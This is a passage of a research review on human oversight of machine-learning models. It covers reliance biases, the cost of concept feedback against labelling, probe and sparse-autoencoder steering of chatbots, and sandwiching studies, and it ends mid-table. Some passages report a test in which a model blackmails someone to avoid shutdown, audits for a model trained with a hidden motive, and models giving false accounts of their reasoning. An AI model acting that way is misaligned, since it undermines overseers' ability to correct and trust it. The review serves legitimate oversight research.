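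People who saw the model's worst mistakes first showed the clearest drop in reliance, which led He and colleagues to warn against bad first impressions, but the differences between practice orders were not statistically significant. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied the order of mistakes more thoroughly in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, which reports two experiments with 713 people in total.

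Participants viewed blurred photographs in which a fictitious classifier had drawn a box to mark a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the classifier's mistakes came mostly early for one group, mostly late for another, and evenly throughout for a third. In all three groups, participants' boxes covered about three quarters of the correct area on average.

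Seeing the classifier make mistakes early made people slightly less likely to accept its wrong answers on difficult photographs. Their boxes overlapped with its misplaced ones by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The order of mistakes did not affect how much people said they trusted the classifier.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people halfway through that they were updating the classifier. People then agreed with it just as much if it had previously been bad as if it had been good. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that announcing an update leads people to reset their expectations. This helps when a model has really changed, but people might do it just as readily after an update that left the model's faults in place.

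### When overseers disagree

In most of these studies, each person's feedback affected only their own model. In practice, several people may correct the same model and want different changes. The crowd workers in Wu and colleagues' study differed considerably in how much weight they gave to the model's score, and different people often chose different concepts for the same bird picture.

If disagreements come from occasional slips, a majority vote can help. If five people independently judge whether a model should use a particular word, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if the word is misleading, like "problems" in product reviews, each person might have only a 40% chance of being right. The majority will then be right 32% of the time, so pooling answers makes the result worse.

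Other disagreements are about what the model ought to do. Two people might know exactly how a loan model uses an applicant's age and still disagree about whether that is fair. A vote can decide which rule the model follows, but it does not show that the outvoted people were wrong.

### What better design could prevent

Wu's participants would have seen that their corrections were not improving the model if they had tested it on data that played no part in those corrections. The overseer should use such data sparingly, because anyone who checks it after every change will begin to tailor the model to it. Wu and colleagues suggest that interactive programs could use a statistical method that limits this problem while allowing repeated checks.

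The test data must also be able to show whether the fault was fixed. If most waterbirds in the test pictures are on water, a model that stops using the background may score lower even though it has become more reliable on other backgrounds. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the average Clarify participant's correction would have looked like a failure, although it raised worst-group accuracy on these birds. To judge it properly, someone has to collect enough pictures of birds in unusual places, which requires already suspecting that the model uses the background.

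Better displays could reduce some of the other problems. A program could ask for the person's own answer before showing the model's, as He and colleagues did, so that the model cannot influence the first answer. It could also state when the model will learn from feedback and report its measured accuracy after each update, so that people don't have to rely on their impressions. A practice exercise could include mistakes about as often as the model makes them. These proposals are reasonable, but none of these studies tested whether they work.

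Honeycutt and colleagues recommend letting people influence how a model behaves instead of only asking them to fix its errors. Their experiments give this limited support, because people who chose words for the textbook classifier trusted it no more than people who gave no feedback.

Failures are hardest to prevent when the overseer does not know the right answer. The Delft researchers could tell participants which hotel reviews were fake because they already had the answers. Testing a model on new data also requires correct answers. Pooling several people's judgements works only if most of them are right more often than they are wrong. A better display can make a model's reasons easier to read, but a person who knows too little about the task may still be unable to tell whether those reasons are good.

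## What the feedback costs compared with labelling examples

One correction to a concept can replace hundreds of labels, but the minutes a person spends giving it are only part of the cost. Labelling has most of the same costs in different proportions:

| Cost | Instance labels | Concept-level feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The person's time | A few seconds for each of many examples | Seconds or minutes per correction |
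| Preparation | Examples to label | Concepts the software can recognise, and a display that shows them |
| Retraining | Needed | Needed, unless the correction only changes a weight |
| Checking the result | Needs separate examples with known answers | Needs the same, including examples that reveal the fault |
| Harm to other predictions | A wrong label usually does little damage | A correction can lower overall accuracy, as Clarify's did |

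Preparing the concepts can take longer than correcting the model. The practitioners pruned concepts in 34 seconds per model, but someone first had to give the model its concepts. At 100 example pictures per concept, a list of ten could need up to 1,000 pictures. A developer only has to do this once, and many overseers can then use the same list.

### Three and a half hours or three minutes

Clarify's users spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite labelling times from *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022). In that study, 24 participants, most of whom had never labelled data before, chose one of ten labels for each picture. Those who worked quickly took about 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits.

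The four groups in the Waterbirds training set add up to 4,795 pictures. At the same pace, marking each background as land or water would take:

4,795 / 100 × 4.4 = 211 minutes, or about 3.5 hours

The exact pace matters little. *A Taught-Obesrve-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision* (2017) uses an estimate of 1.6 seconds for a yes-or-no question, which would cut the total to 2.1 hours. For *INQUIRE* (2024), a test of image search, people took 3.3 seconds to judge whether a picture matched a description, which would raise the total to 4.4 hours.

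However, the 2.7 minutes covered only the waterbird class. Labelling the backgrounds of the 1,113 pictures in that class would take 49 minutes. The extra labelling would also produce a better model, since training with group labels gave higher worst-group accuracy than the average participant's best description.

Clarify also needs labelled pictures from outside the training set to show people the model's errors. Labelling 1,000 of these at the same pace would take 44 minutes, and probably longer if the labeller had to identify birds. When Chang and colleagues asked people to label old Japanese characters carefully, they took more than ten minutes to label 100 and were right only about 60% of the time. Someone marking backgrounds would also need separate pictures to check the result, but could start without them.

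Lee and colleagues could use CLIP without retraining it, but training a similar model for a specialised field would cost far more than a few hours of labelling. Some descriptions also fail, so an overseer might have to collect several and would need test pictures with known backgrounds to choose the best one.

### Thirty-seven people and their comment filters

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of feedback. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. Each imagined running a YouTube channel and built filters to remove unwanted comments about gun control. They first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers judged each participant's filters against those labels.

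Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

- In the first, they labelled comments, and the software chose the ones it was least sure about.
- In the second, they wrote rules, such as removing comments that contained both an insult and the name of a political party. The software suggested similar words.
- In the third, they described unwanted comments in a prompt to GPT-4, a large language model, and could add examples.

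The researchers tested each filter every 30 seconds. The table shows how far prompts were ahead in recall (the share of unwanted comments removed) and in precision, in percentage points:

| | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, compared with labels | 19.0 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| Recall, compared with rules | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.2 |
| Precision, compared with labels | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
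| Precision, compared with rules | 3.1 | −1.6 | −2.3 |

All the differences in recall were statistically significant, but the only significant difference in precision was between prompts and labels after five minutes. Prompts also had the highest final F1 score, 14.1 points above labels and 10.5 above rules.

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the three systems. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments, so a 20-point gain in recall means removing about seven more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay the same, the prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that people wanted to keep. Some participants would have accepted this, but others cared more about not losing harmless comments.

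Prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average, then improved little. Rules kept catching more unwanted comments throughout the session, but their precision fell during the first five minutes and did not recover. Labels started with very low precision, which rose quickly in the first five minutes, while recall improved slowly.

Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, because narrowing took more thought. This helps explain why recall rose more than precision. Some also struggled to explain fine distinctions to GPT-4, such as the difference between a threat and a comment that merely used the word "shoot". They pasted in misclassified comments as examples or listed forbidden words, which made their prompts resemble the other two methods. Even then, GPT-4 sometimes kept a comment they had given as an example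 of what to remove.

People looked at 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 133 while labelling and 127 while writing rules. But they found labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing prompts or rules, and no system was a clear favourite. Labelling was easiest for people who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't define it. Rules suited specific events, and prompts suited general preferences that people could state clearly.

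The experiment does not isolate the effect of the feedback, because the prompts went to GPT-4 while the labels trained a much simpler classifier. Some of the prompts' advantage probably came from the stronger model. Participants were also building new filters, not looking for a fault in an existing one.

Checking a filter can take longer than making it. At the labelling group's pace of 133 comments in 15 minutes, labelling the 100 test comments would take about 11 minutes, whereas most of a prompt's improvement took half that time.

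### What newer models have made cheaper

That study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far more capable and would probably misread fewer prompts. Wang and colleagues also sacrificed some quality for speed by having GPT-4 judge comments in batches of ten, which may no longer be necessary. A better model still can't follow a distinction that the person has not managed to express, although it could ask about unclear cases.

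Newer models have also made labels much cheaper. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), labelling 1,000 examples with GPT-4.1 cost between half a cent and 13 cents. Chang and colleagues paid about 18 cents for each quick human label, though that included time for instructions and a questionnaire.

Software can also speed up human labelling. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement* (2025), people took an average of 146 seconds to label a video when AI had suggested labels, compared with 190 seconds without suggestions. People may have saved some of that time by accepting suggestions too readily.

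With better search, people need to label fewer examples. In *The Search for Squawk* (2025), experts used a search tool to find recordings of particular animal sounds, then spent about five seconds reviewing each clip. For one coral reef sound, 28 minutes of review produced a nearly perfect classifier. Non-experts might be slower or make more mistakes.

These developments weaken the argument that concept-level feedback saves labelling time. Software could mark thousands of backgrounds very cheaply, but only after someone suspects that the background matters.

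### Sharing the work of checking

Several people can divide the work of finding a model's errors. *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants* (Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 48 students who had little or no programming experience. Each had ten minutes to find the mistakes made by a program that had sorted almost 200 messages into four topics with 85% to 88% accuracy. They did this once alone and three times with the judgements of one, six or 11 earlier participants on screen.

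The last two columns below are calculated from the averages, counting ten minutes for everyone who contributed:

| Other people's judgements shown | Errors found | Errors missed | Extra errors found per added person | Errors found per ten minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 15.8 | – | 12.7 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

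The second person found more than four extra errors, but the last five people found only about half an extra error each, and they often checked messages that others had already checked. Some of this repetition was useful, because a majority could overrule one person's mistake. The group of six wrongly approved 8.2 of the program's errors on average, compared with 3.1 for one person and 6.9 for the group of 11. Six people checked many more messages than one person, but their checks overlapped too little for them to catch each other's mistakes.

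Participants did not work less when they could see other people's judgements, and they felt less frustrated when those judgements came from at least six others. Sorting the messages by the program's uncertainty may also have helped. People who spent more time with the messages sorted this way found about as many errors as others did with judgements from the next larger group, but they chose this order themselves, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

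The twelve people in the largest condition spent a total of two hours. At the pace of EluciDebug's labelling group, one person could judge all the messages in about 33 minutes. For a task this small, it would take less time to give each person different messages and have a second person check only the doubtful ones.

### Why silence is not approval

People can also check a model during their normal work by correcting the mistakes they notice. This takes little extra time, but a missing correction is hard to interpret. Someone who leaves an email in the wrong folder may agree with the program or may not have looked at the email.

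Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, described this with a probability. If ε is the chance that a person is too busy to respond, and p is the chance that they would agree with the model's answer, then:

chance of silence = ε + (1 − ε) × p

Suppose a model gets 75 out of 100 answers right, and a user corrects every error they see but is too busy to check 60% of the answers. The user will correct 10 of the 25 errors and leave the other 90 answers alone, including 15 that are wrong. If the software counts silence as approval, one in six of the "approved" answers will be wrong, and retraining on them will reinforce the model's mistakes.

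SURF estimates how busy each person is by comparing their responses with other evidence about the same items. If someone often doesn't correct answers that other people have corrected, SURF gives less weight to that person's silence.

Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF on pictures of handwritten digits with simulated users. In one test, the model was wrong half the time and users who responded were right 75% of the time, with five users assigned to each picture. When nobody was busy, a majority vote that counted silence as agreement gave the correct label for 97.2% of the pictures. When each user was busy half the time, this fell to 61.6%, while SURF still got 93.7% right. SURF did worse than other methods when users made many mistakes and the model made few.

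The same problem affects feedback on concepts. The third of participants who never edited a concept in the email and sparrow studies may have agreed with the model or ignored the controls. A program with only one overseer has no other people's corrections to compare, so it would need another way to distinguish these cases, such as a button for confirming that a concept is correct.

### When each kind of feedback is cheaper

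A person could label about 60 easy pictures in the 2.7 minutes it took to write a description, so labelling takes less time when a few dozen examples are enough to fix the model. It can also be less work when people recognise the right answer but can't explain it, or when nobody has built the concepts and display that other feedback requires.

Describing a fault takes less effort than labelling examples when the fault affects many examples, the person can name it, and the software already recognises the concept. The advantage is greatest when the available data are misleading. If the model already has a list of concepts, removing some of them takes even less effort, since the model may not need retraining. For text, a rule is often enough if a few distinctive words identify the cases that matter.

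Correcting concepts one picture at a time rarely saves effort, since people took about 46 seconds to go through 32 concepts, and labelling an easy picture takes about three seconds. Correcting concepts makes more sense when the person doesn't know the right label.

Combining descriptions with labelling can also reduce the work. In *Agile Modeling* (2023), a person describes a visual concept in a few phrases, and the software uses them to find pictures for the person to rate. The software can search millions of pictures and return a new model in under three minutes. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who find prompts hard to write could instead label a few examples and have a language model propose a description that fits them.

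## Steering language models through concepts

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so a developer can count how many answers a correction fixed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most requests have many acceptable answers. It usually has no ready-made list of concepts either, so someone has to find the concepts in the model's internal activity or state them in words.

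Corrections are also harder to confine to one subject in a language model. Pruning "cat" for the keyboard class did not change the weights of any other class. But a chatbot has no separate set of weights for travel advice, so a change meant for one subject can affect others.

### Reading a concept and adding it

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues studied how a chatbot's answers depend on who the user seems to be. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta that represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers at each layer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from these numbers, much as Kim and colleagues had found a direction for "striped" in an image network.

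The researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations, each labelled with the age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status of its imaginary user. To read gender, for example, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations x at the last token. The probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight from a list θ, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability with the formula from the sparrow example.

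To steer the model, software adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model writes:

new x = x + N × v

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, x = (−0.5, 0.5), and θ and v for "male" are both (0.8, 0.6). The sum is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, which gives a 48% probability that the user is male. Adding 2 × v changes the activations to (1.1, 1.7), the sum to 1.9 and the probability to 87%.

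The probe's reading is bound to rise in this example because the software moved the activations in the direction the probe measures, but the chatbot's answers may not change. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, for each characteristic. They generated two answers to each question, steering towards opposite values such as "male" and "female", and checked whether GPT-4 could tell which answer was which.

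They tried this with reading probes, trained on the added sentence, and control probes, trained on the last token of the user's own message.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading: reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy in reading: control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Success in steering: reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
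| Success in steering: control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The best direction for displaying a concept was not the best one for changing it. If a program uses the best set of probes for each task, people will see one measurement and change a slightly different one.

The test used questions whose answers might depend on the user, so it could not show how steering affected unrelated answers. Even on relevant questions, steering could change more than the advice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. Someone who used that control to get suggestions for cheaper travel would also have received false information.

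### A dashboard of the chatbot's assumptions

The researchers built these probes into TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can pin an estimate, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Pinning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is more like intervening on a concept bottleneck model than like pruning.

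Nineteen people tried it. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and most had a background in science or technology, so their results are weak evidence about non-expert overseers. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a trip and an exercise plan. They used the plain chatbot for one task, the chatbot and the panel without its controls for another, and the chatbot and the panel with its controls for the third.

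After six turns of conversation, the panel's estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The panel's estimate could be wrong about the user but still match how the chatbot treated them. One man had said nothing about his gender, but the panel showed "female" and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of match several times. It is more useful to someone trying to correct a chatbot than an accurate guess about the user, because if the panel had shown "male" while the chatbot suggested dresses, the man would have had nothing on the panel to correct.

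Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many of them by experimenting with the controls. One participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one when he set socioeconomic status to low. Three people got longer and more detailed answers after setting gender to male. The panel probably helped by showing participants what to look for, since the people in Adebayo's study struggled to find faults they had no reason to suspect. But it covered only the four characteristics the researchers had chosen. They had dropped a "non-binary" category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

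These discoveries are also single observations. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a person who compares two answers may attribute a chance difference to the control. An overseer would need to repeat the comparison several times to be sure.

Users could correct the chatbot's estimate of a characteristic but not how the chatbot used it. This was enough for the man who was offered dresses, because the estimate was wrong and he would have welcomed advice based on his real gender. But another user, a woman, got better answers after she set her gender to male. She objected that the chatbot gave women worse answers, and the only remedy on the panel was to enter something false about herself. Setting "water background" to 0 for a picture that contains water also means entering something false to get a better result.

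Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates about them (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0). They were significantly more willing to use the full dashboard than the plain chatbot. They did not fill in a questionnaire after using the panel without controls, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of seeing the estimates from that of changing them. Ten people linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the estimates were right, and discovering stereotyped answers often lowered that trust. Five were uncomfortable seeing the estimates.

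None of these measures shows whether the controls improved the answers. The researchers chose tasks that suited open-ended discussion, and a question about a birthday outfit has no correct answer to compare responses with.

### Searching among 400,000 features

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to train them on. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from a model's activity. It converts the activations x into a list of feature values z, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list:

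z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstructed x = W_dec z + b_dec

The weights W and constants b are learned, and f typically replaces negative values with zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec. Software can add this direction to the activations, like Chen's v.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model that has 2,304 activations per token at each of 26 layers. Its autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, or about 426,000 in total. That is too many to read through, so users type in a concept, and the software finds features with similar descriptions. A language model wrote those descriptions from the passages that activated each feature most strongly.

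The descriptions can be incomplete. In one example, a search for "plant" led to a feature described as references to plants and related topics, but the feature also responded strongly to a passage in which "plant" meant a factory. As expected, strengthening the feature added more plants to a story about a garden. But someone who weakened it to stop a chatbot from talking about gardening might also change how the chatbot writes about industry.

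Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not reveal what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results, compares two features that respond to the word "green" in similar contexts. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed its answer from "green" to "red". Suppressing the other had no effect, apparently because that feature helps the model write the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

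The same researchers tested how well a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, could pick out the effective feature from groups of three to five similar-looking features. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. The test used only ten groups and no human judges, but a person choosing features by their descriptions would face the same difficulty.

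An overseer who suppresses the wrong feature could leave a dangerous fault in place. The researchers found several features related to desperation and strengthened each in a test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one led the model to attempt blackmail. The others seemed to concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it, so suppressing one of them would probably not have made blackmail less likely.

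Twelve computer science students, all of whom had taken part in research on language models, tested ConceptViz. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a program meant for a broader audience. It presents several technical analyses of a language model, each with an explanation written by another AI model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates tested ELIA, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models.

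Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each of ELIA's three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the program lowered the barrier to understanding. But scores this high leave little room to detect differences between groups, and even the novices were studying computer science. The questions also tested whether participants understood the analyses, not whether they could correct the model. Neither study shows whether a person without technical training could find the right feature and use it to fix a fault.

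ELIA also checks its written explanations against the data they describe. It confirmed 89% of the claims about which words had influenced an answer, and over 90% of the claims on its other two pages. The text therefore usually matches the analysis, though the analysis itself could still be wrong about the model.

### Translating activity into sentences

A newer method uses no list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain the relevant information if the activation can be recovered from it.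 The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a source the text never mentioned. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

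The researchers could also steer the model by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model was going to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", among other words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

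In principle, an overseer could correct a model this way without knowing anything about features or directions. But the method's designers made these edits themselves, choosing where to apply them and how strongly. They did not test whether lay people could do it in this work.

An overseer would also need to know whether the description was right. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that anyone can check a claim about a text against the text itself, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check. Those are the claims an overseer would most want to act on. In one test, AI auditors looked for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Even with the descriptions, they found it only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without them.

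Anthropic used these descriptions in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but it tries to confirm their findings by other methods before fully trusting them. It also considers the method too expensive for monitoring a model at large scale during training. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that better tools for inspecting internal activity are becoming more urgent, because problems may get harder to catch by reading what models write. Lindsey's team has also shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work with earlier benefits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

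Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a network's own neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. It estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one large language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, overseers might be able to work with the model's own neurons instead of an approximation. They would still need to know which neurons affect the behaviour they want to change, as the two "green" features show.

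### Telling the model what to do

Most people steer a chatbot by writing instructions, which need no access to its internal activity. Five of Chen's participants said, without being asked, that they preferred clicking a control to typing a long prompt about themselves. But users can write instructions for corrections that they could not express through the panel, such as "give women as much detail as men".

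Non-experts find it hard to write good instructions for language models. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The participants tried changes as ideas occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and often judged an instruction by a single success or failure. They also tended to instruct the chatbot as they would a person, and were reluctant to give it examples of good answers, even though examples often work well.

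Petridis and colleagues (2023) built a program, *ConstitutionMaker*, for people who can see what is wrong with an answer but struggle to turn that into a rule. The user praises, criticises or rewrites an answer, and a language model converts the feedback into a general principle, which the program adds to the chatbot's instructions. For example, the man who was offered dresses might write "I'm not a woman", and the program might propose "Do not assume the user's gender when recommending clothes". The 14 participants found using the program easier and less mentally demanding than writing principles themselves, and felt that the resulting principles guided the chatbot better.

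These ratings show that the program was pleasant to use, but not that the chatbot behaved better in conversations the participants never saw. A badly worded principle could also do harm in those conversations without its author noticing. The example above would stop the chatbot from guessing that the man is a woman, but might also stop it from using his gender when he wants it to.

Current models follow instructions far better than those of 2023, which should remove some of the difficulties that Zamfirescu-Pereira's participants had. But better instruction-following will not help people who cannot put a distinction into words, a problem that also affected the undergraduates who wrote comment filters for GPT-4. It will not make people test their instructions on more than one conversation, either.

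Users can't reliably check whether the chatbot followed an instruction by asking it. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. The reasoning that many newer models write out before answering may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

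If someone told a chatbot to give women as much detail as men, a dashboard would not show whether it had complied, because the dashboard could correctly show "female" either way. To check, the person would have to ask the same questions with the gender set to female and then to male, and compare the answers.

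## Overseeing tasks the overseer cannot judge alone

People can find faults by comparing a chatbot's answers only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can do this for travel tips, but not for contract law or specialist code. Researchers can still study oversight of such tasks if experts know the right answers and take no part until the end of the study.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. The name "sandwiching" refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, an experiment runs in a loop:

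1. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task well. They can use any technique they like, but they cannot consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. The experts grade the result.
4. If the result is poor, the researchers improve the technique and start again.

The aim is to find a technique that works the first time, because nobody will be able to carry out step three when a model is more capable than any expert.

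In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading medical literature. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence. But a model that had thoroughly learned an outdated treatment could pass that test.

### The first experiment with people

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of the experts. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and gave each task to five of them. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. In the other, they answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question. Participants could discuss the questions with a chatbot.

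| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. For the story questions, they often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text, which let them check an answer without reading the whole story.

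The figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better unaided than the others, and better than the model. This makes sense in an experiment about non-experts, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a model that knows more than any expert would not have those answers.

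The participants were sometimes confidently wrong. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, but 19% of those answers were incorrect.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simple explanation for the success on exam questions. Participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, while the model is right 65% of the time on both kinds of question:

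person alone = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%

person with the model = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%

These invented numbers come close to the real results, although the person never evaluates anything the model writes. The explanation is uncertain, because people probably also had longer conversations about harder questions. The story questions did not show the same pattern. If the explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models learn what only people know now. The chatbot in this experiment dates from 2022, and the same participants would have much less to add to a current model.

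### Law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

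In the first study, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions. For each one, they guessed, discussed the question with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, and answered again. The instructions recommended techniques that had seemed to help Bowman's participants, such as asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

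Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. This was still significantly below the model's own 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People who read both arguments scored 73% and those who did not scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Each participant had one question that the model had originally answered wrongly. Only 72 of the 192 participants (38%) got theirs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who had read both arguments did better on these questions, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

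In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Those 40 cases show some skill at oversight, but looking for contradictions would not expose a model that was wrong but consistent.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork. Few had professional experience in medicine or law. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online.

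Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single verb, and the list recommended looking up both verbs first. Help like this could reduce a question about an unfamiliar language to two easy lookups.

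Overall, the lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. Among the 67 people in the first round of the study, those with the lists did significantly worse. In the second round, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the difference was not significant.

Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion could help, but participants had to work out which one.

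Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong legal argument may contain nine true statements and one false one that decides the case. Someone who confirms several of the true ones may feel they have checked the argument.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

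### Showing evidence without a verdict

A larger study had more success by withholding the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked hundreds of people from Prolific to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers selected participants for general competence, not fact-checking skill. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, collected quotations and gave a verdict on each sentence.

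The AI fact-checker judged about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the average participant about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of participants was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's work to different groups, with about 70 people in each. The table gives individual participants' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences:

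| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
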